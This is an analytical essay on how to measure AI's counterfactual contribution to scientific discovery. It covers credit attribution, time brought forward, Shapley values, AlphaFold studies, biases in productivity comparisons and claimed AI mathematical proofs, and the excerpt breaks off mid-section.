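# Measuring how much AI really contributes to scientific discovery

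## What it means to credit a discovery to AI

Making a scientific discovery means finding out something new about the world and establishing that it is true. Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of this work, including to search the literature, predict protein shapes, propose drug molecules and prove theorems, and AI companies have begun to publicly credit discoveries to their models. AI's *counterfactual contribution* is the difference between what happened with AI and what would have happened without it. It measures how much AI adds, not how often people use it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so people have to estimate the difference, for instance by looking at how close rival teams were to the same result.

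The answer affects estimates of how much AI could raise economic growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast two economists who study growth. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.90 percent to GDP over ten years. He leaves out AI's effects on science because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within the decade. Chad Jones has explored, as a thought experiment, a scenario in which AI substitutes for people in innovation and the economy grows by perhaps 10 percent a year. Much of the difference between the two figures depends on whether AI speeds up the production of new ideas.

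### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who credits a discovery to AI may mean only that researchers used AI. Or they may mean that AI performed a decisive step, such as supplying the key hypothesis or the hard part of a proof, or that the discovery would have come later or never without AI. Only the last claim is about AI's counterfactual contribution, and people often defend it with evidence for one of the others.

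Even the use of AI is hard to track. In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi complains that journals and conferences mostly ask authors a yes-or-no question about whether they used AI, so authors give the same answer for a grammar check as for an AI-generated hypothesis. The paper cites an analysis of 950,000 papers which estimated that 9 to 16 percent involved AI, while fewer than 3 percent disclosed it.

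Labels such as "human-proved" and "AI-proved" don't show who made the decisive step in a proof. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in information theory, describes two opposite cases. In one, people develop most of a proof and AI clears a single decisive obstacle. In the other, AI generates most of the argument, but the argument depends on one crucial human correction. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) documents a similar split in scientific software and concludes that credit should follow "irreplaceability, not volume". An AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) did most of the coding and debugging. The supervising physicist put in a small fraction of the time but made every decisive judgment, including redesigning the architecture and choosing the correct formula.

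That is a good rule, but the credit it assigns depends on whether we imagine replacing the AI with another AI or with no AI at all. The study gives the agent little credit for its bug fixes because any capable coding agent could have made them. Without any AI, though, the physicist would have had to make those fixes by hand, and the software might have arrived much later.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) combines the claims into one standard. It would give an AI system substantive credit when evidence shows that the key hypothesis, the crucial experiment or proof and the main interpretation of the results all came from the system, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without its help. This seems a reasonable standard for prizes, but as a measure of AI's contribution it would miss AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its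 amino acid sequence, whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Caparelli Piochi sorts AI systems into four levels, from tool to autonomous discoverer, and uses AlphaFold as his example of a tool. AlphaFold chose no research question and interpreted no results, but it may have sped up more discoveries than any autonomous agent has.

A dispute in September 2026 involved all three claims. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude had found an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, whose function is still unknown, resembles CRISPR, the repeating bacterial DNA that led to gene editing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review, 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around an enzyme that biologists already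 knew about.

Nobody disputes that Anthropic used AI, but some biologists disputed whether AI took the decisive step. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen questioned whether the discovery depended on AI, saying his team had already found the pattern. If he is right, the *time brought forward* (how much earlier a discovery came than it would have come without AI) is close to zero, even if the agents had little help. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude. He wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, which Anthropic denies.

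An earlier episode in mathematics went better for AI, but still left open what would have happened without it. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind a long list of unsolved problems. From October 2025, AI tools helped to move about 100 of them into the "solved" column within months, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. Most of that help was literature search, in which ChatGPT found a solution that someone had already published. In at least two cases, though, a model built an original proof with little human input. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved one such case, problem 728, "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt. As far as anyone knew, the result was new, although similar results by similar methods already existed.

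AI did perform the decisive step there, but its contribution may still have been small. Tao has also cautioned that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that mathematicians never seriously studied many of the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. Without AI, one of those easier problems might have stayed unsolved for decades because nobody worked on it. AI would then have brought the answer forward by a long time, but having it early would be of rather little value. An estimate of AI's contribution therefore needs to include both the time brought forward and the value of having the answer early.

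### The chain of discovery

A discovery usually involves several steps. Someone asks a question, forms a hypothesis and tests it, then other people confirm the result, and eventually someone puts it to use. People use the word "discovery" for different steps, which explains some of the disagreement over the enzyme.

Agrawal and colleagues divide the early part of the chain more finely, into question, idea, design and testing. They follow a team that wants a small molecule to bind to a malfunctioning protein. The question arises because no known molecule does so. At the idea stage, the team uses existing knowledge to identify a family of molecules worth searching and sets the criteria for success. It then designs specific candidates and tests whether they bind.

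AI can contribute at each of these points. For the question stage, Agrawal and colleagues describe work by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who started from the fact that a defendant's appearance predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial. Their algorithm altered mug shots step by step to make release more likely. Human evaluators then described the altered faces as better groomed and fuller, and few people would have thought to ask about fullness.

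A team that can combine any of *A* existing ideas faces 2^*A* − 1 possible combinations, which is more than a billion for only 30 ideas. Models that predict which combinations look promising can narrow the search. Agrawal and colleagues see the greatest potential so far at the design stage, where the search space is too complex for a human mind but there is plenty of data to train a model. Their main example is AlphaFold.

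Testing has proved harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes "virtual cell" models, which aim to predict how a cell will respond to a drug without a laboratory experiment. But the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Confirmation also differs by field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system.

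Agrawal and colleagues express the dependence between stages as a product:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here ω is the productivity of science as a whole, and the four terms are productivity in generating questions, ideas and designs, and in testing. If any term is close to zero, so is ω. The formula can overstate AI's contribution, because it implies that a tenfold improvement in ideas gives ten times the output if the other terms hold steady. A laboratory with a fixed number of benches will not manage that, because the extra hypotheses will queue for testing. Hall reports that in a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have drawn in too many heavy AI users. A count of candidate molecules is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how many medicines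 will result.

### Drug development as a test case

Drug development follows the same steps, with a regulator involved at several of them. Scientists first search for or create compounds that might become medicines. They then run *preclinical* tests, in the laboratory and in animals, to judge whether a compound is safe enough to try in people. Most compounds get no further. Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014) estimates that about 5,000 to 10,000 compounds are dropped for each drug that reaches the market.

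Human trials come in three phases, which FDA's *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out as follows.

- **Phase I** enrols 20 to 100 people for several months. It tests mainly safety: how much of the drug the body tolerates, and with what acute side effects. About 70 percent of drugs move on.
- **Phase II** enrols up to several hundred patients for anything from several months to two years. It looks for signs of efficacy and collects more safety data. About 33 percent move on.
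- **Phase III** enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years, to establish whether the drug actually benefits the people it is meant for. Its size also brings out rarer side effects.

The company then submits its animal and human data to the FDA, which decides on approval. *Attrition* is the loss of candidates that fail, or that companies drop, at each stage. By the FDA's round figures, about 23 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I reach Phase III.

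Drug development is an unusually good place to measure what AI adds. There are many drug candidates, so we can compare those that AI helped design with the rest instead of relying on anecdotes. They all face the same final test, a Phase III trial, which measures whether patients do better, however the molecule was designed. If AI picks better molecules, fewer of them should fail. Much of the record is also public, because US law requires sponsors to register most trials after Phase I.

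The drawback is that results come late. The three phases of clinical trials together take from roughly two years to nearly seven, not counting preclinical work or the FDA's review, so a drug that finishes Phase III today reflects the AI of several years ago. AI is also used mostly before human trials, and the public record includes little about the compounds that companies abandon at that stage.

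### Why forecasters care

Unlike drug research, AI research produces one of its own tools. If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds the research up further. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than any human would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed how such a loop might run in practice. In one scenario, AI first makes research 20 percent more productive. The resulting better models take over more of the work, and the boost grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.

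A loop like this magnifies measurement errors. Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress comes in generations, each of which would take a year without AI, and that every new generation multiplies the pace of research by 1.2. Ten generations then take about 4.2 years, and research ends up 6.2 times as fast as it was originally. If the true multiplier is 1.1, the same ten generations take about 6.1 years, and research ends up only 2.6 times as fast. A forecaster who overestimates AI's contribution by ten percentage points at the start would therefore overestimate the final pace by a factor of more than two.

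The loop need not compound, however. Toner and colleagues describe a version that fizzles, because each improvement in AI yields too little to drive the next one. In another version, human researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work which AI cannot yet do. A third relies on Amdahl's law, a result from computer science about systems with several bottlenecks. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

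1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If *f* is one half, making the automated half ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1.8. Making it a hundred times faster gives just under 2, and no value of *s* raises it above 2. A forecaster could then badly misjudge AI's coding speed and still predict the pace of research fairly accurately, but an error in *f* would throw the prediction off much more.

Data from inside AI companies may not show in time which version is right. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away the other's evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When models took over more research tasks, people who expected slow progress could reply that these were the easiest tasks to specify and grade, and that progress would stall after them. This is a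 reason to look at fields such as medicine, where AI's suggestions have already had to pass a test that neither camp designed.

### Three views of AI's contribution

Three views of the size of that contribution compete, though more than one could be right if fields differ enough.

- **AI already causes major discoveries:** important results exist today that people would otherwise have reached much later or not at all.
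- **Testing, not ideas, limits discovery:** AI produces hypotheses faster than laboratories and trials can check them, so most of the gain waits in a queue.
- **People often credit AI with too much:** they take use or autonomy as proof of contribution, and overlook the human work and the rival teams that would have led to the same result.

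## Ways to estimate what would have happened without AI

All three views rest on a comparison with a world without AI, and people who argue about them often have different worlds in mind.

### Deciding what to remove

An estimate of what AI added to a result depends on whether the comparison removes one model, all current AI, or all computing. If a model proves a theorem that a competitor's model would have proved three weeks later, removing only the first model delays the proof by three weeks. Removing all current AI may delay it by ten years. If the proof requires checking millions of cases, removing computers as well may mean that nobody ever proves the theorem.

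The right baseline depends on its purpose. A government considering a grant to one AI company should ask what that company's models add beyond everyone else's. An economist studying how AI affects growth should compare the actual world with one that has no current AI. A baseline without any computing is mainly useful for historical comparisons.

AlphaFold shows how hard it can be to separate one model's contribution from that of other models. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes CASP, a contest in which teams have predicted protein structures every two years since 1994. The organisers score each prediction out of 100 by comparing it with a structure that experimenters have solved but not yet released. Through 2016, the winners' average scores rarely exceeded 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90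 in 2020, about the level that assessors had long treated as equal to experimental accuracy.

Judging by the earlier pace of progress in protein structure prediction, DeepMind was many years ahead with AlphaFold2. But in July 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold2's accuracy. This would suggest a lead of months if Baker's group had worked independently, but it had already heard DeepMind outline its approach. Nobody knows how long the group would have needed without that information.

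Without AI, the people and money that went into it would have been available for other work. AlphaFold's developers would have worked on something else, and funders might have paid for more experiments. An estimate that removes AI's output but holds everything else fixed will therefore tend to overstate AI's contribution.

### Time brought forward

The next step is to estimate how long the result would otherwise have taken. If others would find it at a constant rate of λ times a year, the average wait would be 1/λ years, so AI brings the result forward by that much on average. This is 10 years at a rate of 0.1 a year and six months at a rate of 2 a year.

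Both rates could apply to the same theorem. Human mathematicians alone might find the proof at a rate of 0.1 a year, while rival AI models raise the total to 2 a year. The company behind the winning model could then truthfully say that AI had saved ten years, although its own model had saved only six months.

The actual wait can differ widely from these averages. The chance that nobody else finds the result within *t* years is e^(−λt). At a rate λ of 0.1 a year, there is about a 10 percent chance that someone would have found it within a year. At a rate of 2 a year, there is about a 14 percent chance that nobody would have found it in that time.

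We usually don't know the rate, so we have to average over the possibilities, and we should average the waits rather than the rates. Suppose rates of 0.1 and 2 a year seem equally likely. The expected wait is the average of 10 years and half a year, or 5.25 years. Averaging the rates first gives 1.05 a year, which wrongly implies a wait of only about 11 months. Nearly all of the expected wait comes from the possibility that nobody was close, so that possibility is the most worth investigating.

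The constant rate is a simplification. Rates often rise as instruments improve and data accumulate, in which case a calculation from today's rate overstates the wait. Rates can also fall if people lose interest in a problem.

### How close were the rivals?

The history of science offers some guide to these rates. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of *multiple discovery*, in which people independently reached the same result, and discussed them in a 1961 paper. Of these cases, 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. Merton argued that multiples are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries had a single discoverer only because others dropped the same work once somebody published.

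A collection of multiples can't show by itself how common they are. The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that Merton's counts roughly fit a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, with an average of one discoverer per possible discovery. If the model is taken literally, a randomly chosen discoverer had a 63 percent chance of having at least one rival who would have made the same discovery. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but it suggests that discoverers with such rivals and discoverers without them are both common.

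Unpublished work gives a cleaner measure, because rivals keep working without knowing about it. In the early 1770s, Henry Cavendish found by experiment how electric force weakens with distance, but he never published the result. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law in 1785. In 1781, Cavendish also found what we now call Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published in 1827. If Cavendish had published, he would have brought the first result forward by about 12 years and the second by about 46.

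In his essay *Leading the Parade* (2024), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth compares some discoverers to the person at the front of a marching band. That person seems to lead, but if they turned into a side street, the band would continue along the planned route. Similarly, if a scientist has rivals close behind, the field would probably make the discovery without them. Elsewhere, Wentworth suggests that nobody else was close to discovering Claude Shannon's information theory. The closest earlier work Wentworth knew of was about 20 years old, and nobody had got much further in the meantime.

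One close rival doesn't make a discovery inevitable. If only five people alive could have made it, the rival's presence was partly luck too. For AI, the number of rivals depends heavily on whether we imagine removing one model or all current AI. A single model will usually have close competitors, because companies train their models on much of the same literature and release them within months of each other. If we remove all current AI, there may be hardly any rivals left, as with the Erdős problems that mathematicians had neglected.

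### Dividing the credit

Time brought forward measures what AI added, but it doesn't determine how to split the credit between AI and the people who worked with it. The simplest rule is to credit each party with whatever would have been lost without it. This works badly when their contributions interact.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, imagines the parties joining one at a time. It credits each with the value it adds on joining, averaged over every possible order. With one human and one AI system there are only two orders, so AI's share is

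½ × [v(AI) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(human)]

Here v is the value a group would achieve by itself, such as its chance of making the discovery. The table compares the two rules.

| Case | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Simple counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0% | 0% | 100% | Human 100%, AI 100% | Human 50%, AI 50% |
| Either suffices | 100% | 100% | 100% | Human 0%, AI 0% | Human 50%, AI 50% |
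| Human is stronger alone | 60% | 10% | 100% | Human 90%, AI 40% | Human 75%, AI 25% |

When two contributors share a discovery, their counterfactual credit adds up to 200 percent if both were necessary and to zero if either would have been enough. Shapley values always add up to 100 percent, so they suit dividing something fixed, such as prize money or royalties.

Counterfactual credit is a better guide to decisions than the Shapley value. Suppose a laboratory's scientists would certainly solve a problem without AI, and AI could also solve it alone. The Shapley value gives AI half the credit, but the laboratory would gain nothing by paying for AI. If the discovery requires both AI and the scientists, the laboratory would be right to value AI at the full value of the discovery, but it can't add this to the value of its scientists.

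The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a separate party. Suppose a discovery requires a human and either of two interchangeable AI models. If we treat the models as one party, AI gets half the credit. If we treat them as two, each gets one sixth, so AI's total share falls to one third even though the work is the same. The Shapley value also requires an estimate of what AI would achieve with no human, a scenario that is often hard even to describe.

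Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for a discoverer, because a discovery belongs to a collective of people and instruments that contribute in different ways and to different degrees. This view fits AlphaFold well, since AlphaFold depended on structures that experimenters had deposited in a public database over decades. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to buy more AI, because describing each member's role doesn't establish what would happen without that member.

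In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman are more willing to name a discoverer, and think it can be an AI system. They reject the idea that a discoverer must understand the field. Jocelyn Bell Burnell was a second-year PhD student when she noticed an odd, regular signal from a radio telescope. She couldn't explain it, but we rightly say that she discovered pulsars. Duede and Friedman think a discovery reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge and that AI can do either, but they don't conclude that AI should win prizes.

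Caparelli Piochi proposes four levels for how journals should report AI's role, which rise with a system's autonomy, its intellectual contribution and the opacity of its reasoning. Journals would require only a citation or a mention in the methods section for a tool, but a section describing its role for an autonomous discoverer. He would not list even an autonomous discoverer as an author, because AI can't answer to a misconduct inquiry or face sanctions. These rules are sensible for disclosure, but they place AlphaFold on the lowest level, so they can't be used to estimate counterfactual contribution.

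### Randomized trials

Each of these calculations needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI. A randomized trial comes closest to observing this, because researchers give AI to a random half of a group, so the two halves differ on average only in whether they received it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial on 31,020 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. For about half of the preprints, the researchers emailed AI-generated feedback to the authors in mid-2024. Within a month, those authors had posted 12.55 percent more revised versions than the control group. In absolute terms the effect was tiny, about five extra revisions per thousand papers. It was concentrated among early-career authors and among papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking countries. Revisions of those papers rose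 by 19.9 percent.

The random assignment makes it fairly clear that the emails caused the extra revisions, but the control group received no email at all, so some authors may have responded to the attention rather than the advice. The value of the revisions is much less clear. Authors in the control group could also use ChatGPT whenever they liked, so the trial doesn't show what would have happened without AI.

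A trial that measured discoveries directly would have to be very large. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 percent chance of a major discovery each year and AI doubles it. Researchers would need about 2,300 laboratories in each group to detect the difference within a year by the usual statistical standards. Trials therefore tend to measure small, frequent outcomes such as revisions or the time to finish a task.

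### Natural experiments

Events sometimes divide people or research topics in a way that resembles random assignment. Hill and Stein found such a division in the release of AlphaFold's predictions. In July 2021, DeepMind published 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins, and it soon added many more. Biologists learned little from the predictions for proteins whose structures experimenters had already solved, but gained new information about the rest.

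Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Only about 8 percent of these proteins had an experimental structure before the release. The researchers counted papers about each protein, leaving out those that reported structures, and compared growth between proteins with and without an earlier experimental structure. Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on the solved ones, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

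This is the best evidence available that AlphaFold changed what biologists study. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They did so before 2021, which supports the assumption, but solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers, depending on how one counts. The comparison also measures only relative growth. If biologists simply moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones, the gap in growth would widen without any increase in total research.

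If AlphaFold caused a 35 percent rise in papers on previously unsolved proteins, it would account for about a quarter of those published in 2024. Yet only about 2 percent of all protein papers that year cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. Papers on unsolved proteins cited them about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones, which is consistent with AlphaFold having an effect. Hill and Stein suggest that many users fail to cite the tool, and others may have built on earlier work that used it. Still, the gap is large enough to leave some doubt about the size of the effect.

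AlphaFold had no visible effect on the number of structures that experimenters deposited, which stayed roughly flat through early 2024, but it did change how they worked. Molecular replacement, a common technique, needs a similar known structure as a starting point. Before AlphaFold, experimenters used it about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close solved relative than for proteins with one. By early 2024 that gap had fallen below ten points, and more than half of these structures started from an AlphaFold prediction.

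Hill and Stein also did not find more early drug research on the newly predicted proteins, measured by published tests of whether molecules bind to them. That estimate is noisy, and companies keep much of this work private. The result is consistent with the idea that biologists must first learn what a protein does before anyone tries to develop a drug that targets it.

Natural experiments this clean are rare, and even a convincing design can't make up for bad data. The best-known apparent example, a study of an AI tool in a materials laboratory, was discredited when MIT said it had no confidence in the data.

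### Comparing users with non-users

It is far easier to compare scientists who use AI with those who don't, but the users may have been more productive even without it.

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, linked 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher than the baseline for structural biology, but published only 2.5 percent more papers. The study compared researchers with similar earlier careers and also looked at those who built on other recent advances, including rival AI methods and non-AI methods. Including these other advances helps separate AlphaFold's own effect from benefits that may come to anyone who adopts a promising new method. The rise in structures was larger for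 AlphaFold than for the alternatives, but the rise in papers was about the same.

Google DeepMind supported the study, and the Innovation Growth Lab states that it kept full control of the method and the report. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that their design can't establish strict causal links, and that they infer AlphaFold use from citations, which probably overstates how much it was used. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that researchers using AlphaFold 2 "see an increase of over 40%" in their submissions of novel structures, which most readers would take to mean that AlphaFold caused the increase.

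Their figure is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed flat. If a third of the people who submit structures had adopted AlphaFold and each had raised their output by 45 percent because of it, the total would have risen by 15 percent. Perhaps fewer than a third adopted it, or non-adopters slowed down. The two studies also use different samples. But a likely explanation for much of the gap is that busy, ambitious laboratories adopted AlphaFold sooner.

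The same problem affects the most widely quoted numbers on AI in science. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts, which identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent. Most of the period predates chatbots, so "AI" here largely means older machine learning methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

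Hao and colleagues class people as AI scientists if they have published an AI-assisted paper, and this alone favours prolific authors. If AI had no effect and a random 0.75 percent of papers used it, someone with 30 papers would have a 20 percent chance of counting as an AI scientist, while someone with three would have a 2 percent chance. With AI papers this rare, the average AI scientist would have about 1 + *c*² times as many papers as the average scientist, where *c* is the standard deviation of paper counts divided by their mean. If *c* were 1.4, which is plausible because scientific output is so unequal, the ratio would be about three.

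That doesn't prove that the real figure is an artifact. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers. They argue that AI itself contributes to it, but acknowledge that they can't fully identify cause and effect. Matching on early careers would not remove the bias from counting, because a scientist who later becomes prolific for any reason still has more chances to publish an AI paper.

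Their other main finding is that AI-assisted research covers a narrower range of topics. They represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far batches of papers spread out. Batches of AI papers were 4.63 percent less spread out than batches of other papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with one another. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data.

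This comparison doesn't involve counting authors, so I find no similar bias in it.

However, it compares AI papers with other papers, and AI appears in under 1 percent of the sample, so it can't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AlphaFold seems to have broadened research in its own field, where both studies found more work on unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans, who also study AlphaFold2, caution that more experimental data doesn't necessarily mean broader data.

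A dispute over language models shows how much the details of such comparisons can matter. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the first abstract that their detector flagged. After adoption, authors' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more on two servers for biology and the social sciences.

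Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, pointed out that this dating rule creates an apparent rise in output even if AI has no effect. By definition, the month before adoption contains no flagged papers. Months without flagged papers tend to have few papers overall, so later output looks high in comparison. In a simplified model where AI has no effect and the detector flags a share *p* of papers at random, output seems to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.3, the apparent rise is 43 percent.

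Renault and colleagues then replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". The apparent gain was 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.36 in their replication with the detector.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the artifact is real but argued that it explains only part of the rise. When they compared their detector with random flags at the same rate, an excess of about 13 to 20 percent remained. Another method, which dated adoption in 2023 and compared output in early 2024 with early 2022, gave 17 to 25 percent. Their most conservative design gave about 7 percent.

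So some association probably remains, but it is well below the original 36 percent. Neither team claims to know how much of it AI caused, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this literature, also treats the question as open. More preprints don't necessarily mean more discoveries. In the original study, papers written without AI were more likely to be published when their prose was more complex, while AI-assisted papers were less likely to be.

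### Rediscovery tests

Another approach is to train a model only on data from before some date and check whether it finds results that people reached later. In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained simple language models on materials science abstracts published up to various years and used them to rank materials that might turn heat into electricity. On average, the top 50 candidates were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied for that purpose within five years.

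If a model trained on data up to 2010 finds something that people found in 2016, it could in principle have brought the result forward by six years. This is an upper limit, because someone would still have had to pick the right candidate from the model's list, believe it and test it.

The main danger is leakage, where later knowledge can get into the training data or the way researchers pose the problem. In the 1970s, a program named BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion, but its creator had already chosen the relevant variables, which was arguably much of the work. CASP largely avoids leakage because the answers are unpublished when teams submit their predictions. But it tests only one step of research, and biologists still run experiments to learn what shape a protein takes when a drug binds to it.

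These tests also include only results that people eventually found, so they can't show whether a model would find things that people would have missed. Those cases matter most to people who expect AI to transform science. A model might do well on the tests and add nothing beyond the results in them, or do poorly and still make discoveries that people would have missed.

### Expert judgment

For a single discovery, asking people who know the field is often the only option. They can say who else was working on the problem, what was blocking them and whether AI supplied what they lacked. Mestre's claim that his team had already seen the pattern in the enzyme data is evidence of this kind, and no statistical study would have revealed it.

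Experts asked what would have happened without AI may have a stake in the answer, as rivals or as users of the tool. They may also find a result obvious once they have seen it. People can misjudge AI's effect even on their own work. In a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Researchers could avoid some of this by collecting estimates before AI attempts a problem. If specialists think people have a 5 percent chance of solving an open problem in any given year, that implies a wait of about 20 years, and a later AI solution can't influence the recorded estimate. Specialists should give separate estimates for people working without AI and for people using existing models. Researchers need the first to measure what AI as a whole contributes and the second to measure what a new model adds.

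## The view that AI already causes major discoveries

The best evidence for this view comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science in the autumn of 2026, when AI solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. On October 6, OpenAI released more than 370 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

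The mathematician Olle Häggström called that day "arguably the most earth-shattering event in the entire history of mathematics". Six weeks later, in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), he wrote that November 20 might now deserve that description instead. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson told readers they could despise or love the AI companies, but should stop denying that AI is solving "dozens of great open problems".

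### Four problems that had resisted experts

Mathematicians had neglected many of the Erdős problems that AI has helped solve since 2025, but they had worked hard on the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how prime numbers thin out as numbers grow. If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, we would expect about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion. The true count differs from this by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which is a million when we count up to a trillion. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof.

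Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20 after months of work with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding real setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For instance, Claude suggested chaining together √*X* copies of a construction called a theta lift, where *X* is the length of a sum over primes. Alpöge thought this one-line suggestion would astonish other mathematicians.

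Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, because a written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages. The code has 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Volunteers from the Lean community verified the proof within about a day.

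The invariant subspace problem had also been open for decades. The problem is to determine whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Such a space extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and an operator is a rule that moves its points around. In three dimensions, a rotation keeps the points on its axis within that axis. The question is whether every operator on the infinite-dimensional space must likewise keep the points of some smaller flat slice within that slice.

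On December 2, Anthropic released a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no for Hilbert spaces, using an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). An internal Claude model produced the paper and a Lean version, and Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Outsiders then rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three separate checkers and confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Mathematicians already had counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces. Per Enflo, who built the first of those, had posted a preprint in 2023 arguing for the opposite answer in Hilbert spaces.

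Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture about quantum computers in 2009. The best-known quantum speed-ups exploit a hidden pattern in the input. Aaronson and Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits, which has no such pattern, with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer.

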